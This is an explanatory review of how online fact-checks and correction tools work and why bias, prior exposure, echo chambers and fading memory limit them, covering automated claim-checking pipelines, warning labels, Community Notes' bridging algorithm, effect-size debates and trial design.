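# How bias, prior exposure and echo chambers weaken online fact-checks, and how to design correction tools for them

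## Correction tools and the five obstacles they meet

Fact-checking means investigating a public claim and publishing a judgement on whether it is true. Organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact do this by hand, but far more claims circulate on social media than their staff can examine. Computer scientists have therefore built software to do part of the work, and social media companies now run systems that show the results to very large audiences.

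Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them means to deceive. Even an accurate claim can mislead. In *The Psychology of Falsehood*, Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues (2025) give the example of an accurate headline about a doctor who died after a second vaccine dose. It left out the cause of death and the doctor's medical history, and it fed false beliefs about the vaccine. A correction is any message that a claim is false or misleading. A correction tool is software that finds, checks or answers false claims, or delivers corrections to people.

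An accurate correction can still change very little. People may never see it, see it too late, disbelieve it, forget it, or find it awkward to act on.

### How software checks a claim

An invented rumour will serve as an example. Ten days before a local election, someone posts in a neighbourhood group that a burst pipe has closed the polling station at Mill Road School, and that its voters must go to a sports hall across the river. In fact the school is open and nobody can vote at the hall.

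Software usually handles such a claim in four stages: choosing claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and writing a justification. Nandi and colleagues take this division from *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024), a survey of systems that explain their verdicts.

In the first stage, a program scans posts for statements that someone could verify and that could do harm. It filters out a complaint about queues but gives a high rank to a specific statement about a closed polling station. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for such systems. Its pipeline adds a search for existing fact-checks at this point. False claims tend to come back in new wording, so a check of a similar rumour about another school may already exist.

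Next the program looks for evidence, such as the election office's list of polling stations. This is hard because posts rarely link to their sources. One task in the 2026 competition is to find the scientific paper behind a post that mentions a study without linking to it. A classifier then compares the claim with the evidence and rates the claim as true, false or something in between.

The justification then explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) notes that fact-checkers have to convince readers of their interpretation, and the need is greater when the verdict comes from an opaque program. A list of the retrieved documents is a weak substitute for a justification because it leaves out the reasoning.

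Not everyone divides the process into the same stages. Caled and Silva (2021), in *Digital media and misinformation*, include a task that tracks how a story spreads and another that sorts related posts and articles by their attitude to it. They leave the final decision to a human, because a falsehood that the software misses goes on spreading, and marking a true story as false amounts to censorship.

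### How the verdict gets to a reader

The fact-check article is the oldest way to deliver a correction. It sets out the claim, the evidence and the verdict at length, but it reaches only people who go and read it.

A warning label is a short notice that marks a post as false or disputed. Facebook's labels came from a programme in which accredited fact-checking organisations flagged posts, photos and videos. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since ended that programme in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026) points out in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote there without it.

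Its replacement is the community note, a correction that users write and rate, and that the platform shows under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A bridging algorithm scores the notes, rewarding approval from people with opposed views instead of counting votes. Such agreement is rare. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta's 1.4 million American contributors had produced a little over 50,000 notes in a year and a half, or roughly one for every 28 contributors. On X, where the format is older, about a tenth of written notes get published. Still, more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026. Meta is now testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, and its Oversight Board has urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board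 asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports.

A neighbour, a health agency or an automated account can also correct a false post by replying in the thread, where bystanders can read the correction too.

The newest form of correction is a chatbot's answer to a user's question. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested several popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) found that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, the British charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims to its staff both before and after it had written about them. The two tests used different claims, so they need not conflict, but Full Fact's result suggests that chatbots may not use a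 fact-check even after it is published.

Correction tools vary in timing as much as in form. In *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions*, Hartwig, Doell and Reuter (2024) reviewed 163 publications and sorted the measures by when they take effect: before a person sees the claim, while they see it, afterwards, when they share it, or whenever they ask.

### Where the technical work stops

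Engineers have put most of their effort into producing verdicts, and much less into what readers do with them. Nandi and colleagues graded seven earlier surveys of misinformation research on their relevance to human cognition, rating three "low" and four "moderate". One of the three rated "low" was *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, for which they recorded nothing on how people think, react or behave. The graders were themselves arguing for a turn towards psychology, and the surveys they rated "moderate" did not ignore the subject. Eldifrawi and colleagues, for instance, earned that grade by discussing user trust and the need for explanations that users can understand.

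*The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023), which shares two authors with that low-graded survey, provides better evidence. The researchers took the 100 most cited papers from a large collection on fact-checking and related tasks, and annotated what their introductions promised. In 56%, the account of how anyone would use the system was vague. In 31%, the system would identify possible misinformation, but the paper did not discuss what would happen next, such as removal, a label or further work by a journalist. Even among accounts that proposed generating justifications, only about one in sixteen mentioned who would use the output, and it was always a professional journalist. Introductions are a rough guide to what people build, and a list of the most cited papers leans towards older ones, but later researchers start from these papers.

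In 2026, the competition that Struß and colleagues describe added the task of writing a full fact-check article from a claim, verdict and evidence supplied by the organisers. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) presents one entry, a system that cleans the evidence, groups it, drafts the article and then repairs the citations. The main score depends on whether the text agrees with an expert's article and cites its evidence correctly and fully. A language model also judges the quality of the writing, but the evaluation does not measure what readers believe.

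Some researchers build systems without testing them on readers. Research on readers has the opposite gap, because it usually tests messages without building the systems. Of the 163 publications that Hartwig and colleagues reviewed, 117 involved no working implementation and only eight included a field study. Participants typically looked at mock-ups in an online experiment. Caled and Silva complained in 2021 that computational tools hardly address the needs of news consumers, and this is still mostly true.

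### The path of a correction

Two lines of research study what happens after a fact-check gives its verdict, and the older one is psychological. Its laboratory studies undermined an assumption science communicators had held for decades, that people hold false beliefs because they lack the facts and that supplying the facts would correct them. In the standard experiment, participants read a report that blames a fire on arson, then a message saying that arson was not the cause. When asked later what the authorities should do, they often still reason as if there had been an arsonist, even when they can recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, meaning that people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after it has been corrected. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues,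 2022) reviews this work.

The other line of research is computational and grew rapidly around the 2016 US election. Its best-known product is Hoaxy, a system from Indiana University that collects tweets linking to unreliable sites or fact-checking sites and maps how each kind spreads. It opened to the public in December 2016. In *Misinformation and Biases Affect Social Media, Intentionally and Accidentally* (2019), two of its makers, Ciampaglia and Menczer, sorted the difficulties into biases in the brain, in society and in the machine.

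Together, the two literatures suggest a path with six steps. Someone has to produce the correction. It has to arrive in time and reach the person, who then has to believe it, remember it and act on it. The four stages cover the first step, production, though checkers bring their own biases to it. Each of the other five steps has a typical obstacle.

**Prior exposure and timing.** Prior exposure means having encountered a false claim before its correction. Suppose a voter called Ruth has seen the Mill Road post in the neighbourhood group, heard it from a friend, and then seen a screenshot of it. The claim now feels familiar, and people treat familiarity as a sign of truth. This tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before is called the illusory truth effect. Knowing the facts does not prevent it. Ecker and colleagues give the example "deer meat is called veal", which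 seems truer the second time even to people who know the word is venison.

Corrections usually start late. *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) tracked about three months of tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and six fact-checking sites, and found that the sharing of fact-checks lagged that of fake news by around 13 hours. The figure compares the total traffic of the two groups, so it shows a general pattern and is a poor guide to the delay for any single story. One remedy is to send the correction to people who have already seen the claim. *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that X was working on alerts for users who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note.

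**Reaching people in echo chambers and filter bubbles.** An echo chamber is a network in which people mostly meet and reinforce views like their own. Ruth's group is one, because nearly everybody in it thinks the council neglects their side of the river, and hardly anybody follows the election office, which has posted a correction on its own page. A filter bubble forms when a ranking or recommendation algorithm narrows what a person sees. If Ruth often clicks on links from one local blog, the platform will tend to show her more of that blog.

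In *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, Shao, Hui and colleagues (2018) used Hoaxy data to map retweets from the six months before the 2016 election, then removed the less connected accounts layer by layer until only the densest core remained. Links to fact-checks almost disappeared toward the core, where users shared the few that remained to mock the fact-checkers or misreport their findings. However, retweets only measure sharing, and someone who never shares a fact-check may well have read one. Ecker and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how much echo chambers affect what people believe.

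**Being believed: confirmation bias.** Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and remember what fits existing beliefs. An example is a football supporter who can list every bad decision against the home side but none in its favour. Motivated reasoning, a related habit, is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Ruth already thinks the council makes voting difficult for people like her, so she needs little proof to believe the rumour, but she reads the election office's denial looking for reasons to doubt it.

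Caled and Silva's list of cognitive weaknesses includes the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it was meant to weaken. That entry is now out of date, since Ecker and colleagues described a developing consensus a year later that even corrections that go against a person's worldview usually do some good. Designers should probably worry more about warnings so general that they make Ruth doubt both the rumour and the official list of polling stations. A warning should improve discernment, the gap between how accurate people rate true items and how accurate they rate false ones. Researchers often report such changes as an effect size, a difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

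**Remembering the correction.** Fading memory is the gradual loss of the correction, or of the link between the correction and the claim. The claim stays in memory alongside the correction, and the two compete. Suppose Ruth accepts the election office's notice on the day she reads it. A week later, on the morning of the vote, she recalls only something about Mill Road and a pipe. The continued influence effect can appear even while the correction is fresh, and time makes it worse.

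**Peer pressure** can stop people from acting on a correction. They go along with friends, family or colleagues to avoid disapproval, and may keep quiet when an uncle forwards a miracle cure to the whole family. Shao and colleagues, in the 2018 study, cite experiments in which people were less inclined to check facts when they felt that others were present. Ecker and colleagues warn that a public correction can embarrass the person who receives it, and suggest that a gentle prompt to think about accuracy may sometimes work better. Ruth eventually looks up the list, sees that the school is open and votes there. But she doesn't correct the rumour in the group because the friend who passed it on is popular there, so the post stays up for neighbours who have yet to vote.

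## Deciding what to measure and what effect to expect

A correction can affect a reader like Ruth, the voter who believed the rumour about Mill Road School, in several ways. She may stop believing the rumour, still half-believe it but decide not to forward it, or come to doubt both the rumour and the election office. A correction tool can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, so anyone building or judging one must first choose which outcome to measure.

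### Belief, discernment and sharing

Researchers often measure belief by asking people how accurate a claim is, then comparing the ratings of those who saw a correction with the ratings of those who did not. Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, note that such ratings are easy to collect but depend on self-reporting. Records of behaviour avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. A click on a warning label shows that someone noticed it, and a long time spent on it could mean careful reading or confusion.

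Discernment, the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items, is usually a better measure than belief in false claims alone, because labels can also reduce belief in true claims. Suppose people rate items from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Without labels, they give false items 40 on average and true items 60, so discernment is 20. With labels, average ratings fall to 30 for false items and 52 for true items, so discernment rises only to 22. Someone who tested only false items would report a ten-point success and miss the eight-point drop for true items.

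Outside the experiment the balance may be worse, because most of what people read is true, and a small loss on each true item can then outweigh a larger gain on each false one. If error is the distance between a rating and the right answer, the labels remove 10 points of error from each false item and add 8 to each true one. In a feed of 100 items, five of them false, they remove 50 points and add 760. At these rates, the labels reduce total error only if more than about 44% of the items are false. A designer shouldn't take this calculation too literally, because it counts all errors equally, and a mistake about a polling station can keep someone from voting while a mistake about a film release does no harm.

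The starting values in the example are close to real ones. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 effect sizes from experiments in which 194,438 people in 40 countries rated the accuracy of news stories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average ratings were 0.36 for false stories and 0.60 for true ones. The pooled effect size for discernment was large (d = 1.12), so most people can tell true news from false when asked to. Their errors were somewhat bigger on true news than on false news (d = 0.32). Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news.

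That conclusion depends on which stories researchers pick. Most of the experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had already checked. In three papers, researchers instead took headlines from news outlets as they were published, and participants were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. People who use a tool that handles new claims will probably behave more like those participants.

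Sharing differs from belief because people share for reasons other than accuracy. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, ran one experiment on belief and another on sharing, both with political headlines. When participants judged accuracy, the truth of a headline mattered about four times as much as whether it suited their politics. When they said what they would consider sharing, they chose 32.8% of the false headlines that suited their politics and only 25.0% of the true ones that didn't. So a correction may change what someone believes without much changing what they share. It can also reduce sharing without changing belief, if people hold back a story they still believe for fear of looking foolish.

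Saying you would share something is also different from sharing it. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that the headlines people say they would share get more tweets and retweets, so stated intentions are useful for comparing headlines. But a label that lowers stated sharing by ten points may not lower real sharing by the same amount, and only a platform's own records can show whether it does. The slowest outcome to appear is a change in the quality of what people post after one of their posts is corrected.

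### Side effects on everything else in the feed

A warning label also changes how people read the posts around it. If some posts carry a label, a reader may assume that the others have passed a fact-check. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect, and their formal model shows that it can occur even when readers reason correctly.

A simplified version of the model, in which checkers never err, needs one line of arithmetic. Let p be the reader's prior belief that a post is true and c the chance that somebody has checked it. A true post never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c. For a post without a warning, the reader's belief should therefore rise from p to

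p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p and c both at 50%, belief rises to 67%. If the reader thinks that checkers get to one post in ten, it rises to only 53%. If the platform also marks checked true posts, a true post stays unmarked with probability 1 − c too, so the two terms cancel and belief returns to p.

The two experiments support this. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used at the time. This group gave false headlines an average rating of 0.187 with the notice and 0.229 without it, while the control group's average for false headlines was 0.220.

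In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and a red "FALSE" stamp replaced the small notice. The control group, which saw no stamps, would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group, which saw the stamp on some of the false headlines, would consider sharing 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines, and would consider sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly less than the control group. However, this group was also less willing to share true headlines without a stamp.

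Both times the side effect was roughly a third as large as the main effect. Pennycook and colleagues infer that labels do net harm if they cover fewer than about a third of false headlines. The break-even point is 32% based on the sharing figures, but nearer a quarter based on the accuracy figures. Few real systems are likely to cover that much, given that X publishes so few of the community notes people write. However, the second experiment began by telling participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, which gave them reason to infer that an unstamped headline had passed. The formula suggests that users who know how little gets checked should make that inference less often.

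Labels that mark pictures as AI-generated have a similar effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,354 people, found that these labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. Participants treated the label as a guide to whether the claim was true, though it described only how the picture was made.

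The other side effect is general distrust. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested for it among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for spotting bad news or news coverage of misinformation, in either the usual version or one the researchers hoped would do less damage. Everyone then rated true and false claims.

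In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician or outlet behind a claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11, compared with the control group. Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself looked like the better design there, lowering ratings of false claims by 0.37 points with no clear drop for true ones. In Poland, however, the same version lowered ratings of false claims by 0.29 points and of true claims by 0.16. Tips for spotting biased news did worst among Americans, who doubted true claims more without clearly believing false ones less. In Hong Kong, no effect was statistically significant.

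Fact-checks improved discernment in the United States. Nothing else tested clearly did so in any of the countries, and one kind of news coverage made it worse in Poland. These results favour correcting specific claims over issuing general alarms about misinformation. When the American participants answered again a week later, both the gains and the distrust had disappeared. A single warning may therefore do little harm, but the experiment didn't test the effect of seeing warnings every day.

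### How large an effect to expect

Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 estimates from 20,963 people and found that political fact-checks had an average effect on beliefs of d = 0.29. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had read a fact-check would hold a more accurate belief than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fact-checks had no effect. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a graded "truth scale", refuted only part of a claim, or dealt with a statement from an election campaign, so correcting rumours before a vote may have a smaller effect.

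Lighter corrections have smaller effects. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain. Short replies from other users slightly reduced belief in misinformation in Brazil and India, though often not significantly, and had even smaller effects in Britain.

For a while, research seemed to show that correcting misinformation about science did nothing. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) pooled 205 effect sizes on false claims, such as the claim that Covid vaccines contain microchips. They concluded that attempts to debunk these claims were on average unsuccessful (d = 0.19, with a confidence interval that included zero). After they fixed some coding errors, the estimated effect fell to 0.11.

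Critics then objected to what the average included. Simmons (2025) published *Meaningless Means #4* on the research-methods blog Data Colada, and Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) published *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* in the same journal as the original.

Suppose belief in a false claim starts at 20 out of 100, rises to 60 after people read misinformation, and falls to 40 after they read a correction. One team compares 60 with 40 and records a correction effect of 20. Another compares 40 with the starting level of 20 and records that 20 points of false belief have persisted. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and put both kinds of result into one average. This correction then scores (20 − 20) / 2 = 0, although it undid half of the rise in belief. The average also depends on how many teams make each comparison. If three teams make the first and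 one makes the second, the same correction scores +10, but if one makes the first and three make the second, it scores −10.

Simmons used the published data to estimate the two effects separately. People corrected their beliefs (d = 0.48), but false beliefs also persisted (d = −0.39), and the two effects nearly cancelled when combined. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original result, but they too found that the effect became significant under other methods of pooling.

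Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling. By "debunking" they meant removing a false belief, so for them zero meant that correction and persistence were equally strong. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, and pooling let them use all the data for their stated aim of studying what makes corrections work better or worse. They also argued that pooling dealt with publication bias. Weak correction and persistence effects both seemed to be missing from the literature, but the combined data looked balanced.

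This last argument is the least convincing, because two collections that lean in opposite directions can look balanced together while each stays as biased as before. The point about definitions is fair, but few readers of an abstract will take "not successful" to mean "removed about half". Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used the result as evidence that corrections are ineffective. Chan and Albarracín went through the same 52 and found only six.

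The two sides now nearly agree on the facts. In the reply, one side puts the correction effect at d = 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and writes that it never meant to suggest corrections had no effect. It is still right that much false belief outlasts the correction, and science may be a hard subject for corrections. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), had found much larger correction effects across subjects, between 1.14 and 1.33. The replying side's findings on what helps also still stand, including that detailed corrections work better and that corrections work less well on politically polarised topics. These findings came mostly from the pooled measure, though, so they share some of its problems.

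Simmons warns against quoting any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them differ too much. Designers still need a figure for planning, and a few tenths of a standard deviation is a reasonable guess for the effect of one correction that people read.

### From a million viewers to the minds changed

Experimenters show the correction to everyone in the treatment group, but on a platform some people drop out at every step, and the losses compound. The shares in this table are illustrative.

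| Step | Share | People left | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the false claim | – | 1,000,000 | – |
| Believe it | 30% | 300,000 | Prior exposure raises this share |
| See the correction | 10% | 30,000 | Late arrival, echo chambers and filter bubbles lower it |
| Change their minds | 25% | 7,500 | Confirmation bias lowers it |
| Stay convinced | 50% | 3,750 | Fading memory lowers it |

The correction has lastingly changed 3,750 minds, or 1.25% of the people who believed the claim. The table doesn't account for peer pressure, which will keep some of those 3,750 people quiet about what they now know. The calculation also assumes that the fact-checkers' verdict is correct, though their own biases could make it wrong.

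There is evidence for some of these shares. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, a trial with 10,600 participants, 31% of the control group believed the false claim chosen for their country. The 25% is in line with the average effect of political fact-checks, 0.29 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve and the top 30% count as believers, a shift of that size leaves about 21%, so roughly three in ten believers stop believing the claim. The 50% is a guess, and may be too high given what Hoes and colleagues found after a week. The share who see the correction varies too much between platforms for a general figure to be meaningful.

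Doubling any one share doubles the result, but retention can at most double and persuasion can at most quadruple, while reach could in principle grow tenfold. Better wording that persuades 30% of readers instead of 25% would change 750 more minds. Showing the same correction to 20% of believers instead of 10% would change 3,750 more. In practice the gain from reach would be smaller, because the people who are hardest to reach are probably also harder to persuade.

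The chain counts only believers who change their minds. It leaves out people whom an early label keeps from believing the claim and the harm to true posts, so a designer should estimate both separately.

### Running a trial

A trial needs randomly assigned groups, including a control group that sees the same posts without the correction. Comparing users who opened a fact-check with users who ignored it can't isolate the correction's effect, because the two groups already differ in other ways.

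Participants should rate false items with a correction, false items without one, and true items. The uncorrected false items reveal any implied truth effect, and the true items reveal any general distrust. Ideally, all the items come from the claims the tool will handle, since famous hoaxes overstate how well readers spot falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay also recommend an analysis that distinguishes between the ability to tell true from false and a general tendency to call things false. Without it, a tool that only makes people more distrustful can seem to improve their judgment.

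Smaller decisions about question order and analysis can also spoil the result. Rating a headline's accuracy makes people think about accuracy, which can affect whether they say they would share it. Pennycook and colleagues therefore distrusted the sharing answers in their first experiment, where each came straight after an accuracy rating, and ran a second experiment that asked only about sharing. They also dropped their plan to average each person's ratings, because it ignored differences between headlines, which vary as much as people do. A result based on a few headlines may not hold for others.

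Detecting side effects takes far bigger samples than detecting main effects. A simple trial needs about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a side effect a third as large needs nine times as many people, or about 1,700 per group. A trial just big enough to show that the label works will usually miss the label's effects on the rest of the feed.

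The same participants should answer again at least a week later, because a correction's effect can fade within days or weeks. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) made the delay itself a treatment to compare different intervals directly.

Because all this costs money, researchers may want to simulate users with language models instead. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether simulated users show the illusory truth effect, one of the best-established findings about real users. They prompted four small models to act as people scrolling through a news feed. Each run had five batches of four posts, with one statement repeated in every batch. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. They collected 336,000 ratings, some for truth and others for importance, interest and sentiment.

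The four models responded differently to repeated statements. Gemma rated them almost a point truer, and its other ratings rose less, which roughly matches the human pattern. Qwen's truth ratings rose by as much, but its importance ratings rose further, so it seemed to rate anything familiar more highly. Llama's truth ratings rose very slightly, and its other ratings fell. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself did.

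If a designer tested a correction on these simulated users, the result would depend on the model chosen. Adding more simulated users wouldn't help much, because each model gave nearly identical ratings when the researchers repeated a run, so a thousand copies would not vary as a thousand people do. Larger and newer models may come closer to human behaviour, but someone would first have to check this against human data for the particular effect being tested. Until then, simulated users are useful for finding software bugs before real participants arrive.

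## Keeping the checkers' own biases out of the verdict

A correction helps only if its verdict is right, and fact-checkers are prone to the same biases as their readers. A fact-checker who already thinks the council runs elections badly will find the Mill Road rumour as plausible as Ruth does. Software has the same problem because it learns from people's earlier verdicts.

### How bias gets into a verdict

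Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, listed the cognitive biases that could distort a fact-check. They define cognitive biases as systematic errors that come from the limits of human thinking. They merged published lists, including Wikipedia's 227 entries, into one list of 221. Two of the researchers then separately reviewed the list, keeping a bias if peer-reviewed work described it, it had a clear definition, and they could think of a situation in which it would affect a checker. After they settled their disagreements, a third researcher reviewed the remaining 39 biases.

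Several of the 39 biases could affect a check of the Mill Road claim. Confirmation bias might lead a checker to search for "burst pipe Mill Road" and never look for the list of open polling stations. Anchoring would make the checker rely too heavily on the first source they opened. A checker who sees that a respected councillor shared the post may believe it for that reason, and one who has read the rumour forty times in a morning may find it more believable because of the repetition, which is called the illusory truth effect. If software suggests a wrong verdict, automation bias can lead a checker to accept it over their own correct judgement.

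The list is useful for knowing which biases to watch for, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Soprano and colleagues deliberately kept unlikely biases in the list, found supporting fact-checking research for only 23 of their 39 scenarios, and ran no experiments.

Biased verdicts can also bias automated checkers, because developers train them on claims that people have labelled true or false. If the labellers went easier on one party, the software probably will too. A human checker who defers to that software then adds another biased label to the next training set. Developers can look for this bias by comparing the software's error rates on claims from each party, provided they have some verdicts they trust.

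Checkers also choose which claims to check. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, cite research showing that PolitiFact rates Republican statements false at about three times the rate of Democratic ones. Volunteers on X also flag Republican posts more often. Researchers have not settled whether checkers select claims unfairly or the parties differ in how often they make false claims.

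### Safeguards for a team of checkers

Newsrooms already have some protection against checkers' biases. At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" and agrees on it with an editor. Two more editors then question the rating, including by asking how PolitiFact has treated similar claims, and the editors vote. Soprano and colleagues warn that this process is still open to anchoring, presumably because everyone starts from the reporter's proposal. An easy fix would be for the editors to write down their own ratings before seeing the reporter's.

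Soprano and colleagues also drew 11 countermeasures from earlier research and matched them to stages of the work. These are the main ones.

| Stage | Countermeasure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | Train the checkers and give them clear instructions | Overconfidence |
| Assigning claims | Pair checkers with claims at random, and give each claim to several people with varied backgrounds | The leanings of any one checker |
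| Finding evidence | Provide a search tool that filters out other outlets' verdicts | Borrowed opinions |
| Finding evidence | Tell checkers when software is advising them | Automation bias |
| Judging | Ask for supporting evidence | Anchoring, and being swayed by wording |
| Judging | Let checkers discuss the claim and revise their ratings | Anchoring, and following the majority |
| Afterwards | Combine the separate ratings | The leanings of any one checker |

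Some of these measures have side effects. Asking for evidence can make checkers cling to their first opinion. Having enough time helps people resist the majority view, but overthinking may strengthen anchoring. A small team would probably gain most from having several different people judge each claim, because this also protects against biases that nobody thought of.

### Using a crowd as the checker

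Hiring several professionals to check each claim is expensive, so researchers have tried using laypeople. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 study in which Allen and colleagues asked small, politically balanced groups of laypeople to rate headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Other results cited in the paper are mixed. One team found that even well-informed crowds with help from algorithms did worse than professionals, while another found that a large enough panel of informed laypeople could beat three journalists. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgements from paid online workers and found that they often agreed with experts' judgements and improved in quality over time.

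Political balance matters because averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If everyone in the group dislikes the council, their errors will mostly point the same way.

On a social media platform, nobody selects a balanced group of checkers. Twitter, now X, began testing Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in the United States in January 2021. Contributors chose which posts to write notes on and which notes to rate. Allen, Martel and Rand found in 2022 that contributors mostly wrote notes on posts by political opponents, and tended to rate notes by the other side's supporters as unhelpful. A simple vote count would therefore favour whichever side had more raters.

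### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Twitter's first rule did count votes. It recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", and outside researchers warned that organised groups could exploit this. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, replaced it with an algorithm that predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

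A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general approve of notes, and a rater's leniency is how much more readily that rater approves of them than average. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a position on a line with zero in the middle. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Note helpfulness is the approval that the other terms leave unexplained, and the platform uses it to decide whether to show the note.

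The program uses only the ratings, with no information about which party a rater supports. It adjusts all the values until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings. Large values carry a penalty, which is five times heavier for the mean, leniency and helpfulness than for the viewpoints. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high helpfulness score only if people with different viewpoints approve of it.

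Suppose two people write notes on the Mill Road post. One sneers at the council's critics and adds that the school is open, while the other simply links to the official list. The raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1 and equal leniency, and the overall mean is 0.30. The sneering note wins over 90% of one camp and 10% of the other. Writing h for its helpfulness and v for its viewpoint,

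0.30 + h + v = 0.90

0.30 + h − v = 0.10

Adding the two equations gives h = 0.20, so v = 0.40. In each camp, 70% of raters find the plain note helpful, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.40. That meets the threshold of 0.40, so the platform shows the plain note and holds back the sneering one. These figures are only illustrative. A higher overall mean would leave the plain note below the threshold too, and in a real fit the penalties pull every value towards zero.

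A vote count could give the opposite result. If 95% of the raters belonged to the camp that liked the sneering note, that note would get 86% approval and pass Twitter's old rule, while the plain note would get 70% and fail.

The real procedure fits the model twice. It first drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, fits the model and gives each note a provisional label. It then drops raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with raters who have written too many poor notes. In the pilot, this removed about half the raters. After the final fit, a note with a helpfulness of at least 0.40 is displayed, one at −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and the rest need more ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists the conditions X has added since, including a limit on how far a note's own viewpoint may be from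 the middle.

No step in this procedure checks whether a note is true. Bridging reduces the effect of partisanship, but a wrong note can still pass if both camps share a misconception. The filter does catch some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread and a senator repeated the claim. AI systems now write some drafts, though people still rate them.

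### What notes do to belief and sharing

Twitter surveyed users outside the pilot to see whether the algorithm picked better notes. In December 2021, people who saw a note picked by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. Notes that passed the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a new survey in April 2022, the algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%. The later figure is more reliable because Twitter had used the December survey to choose between algorithms, and results from such a comparison tend to overstate how well the winning algorithm performs. Notes worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

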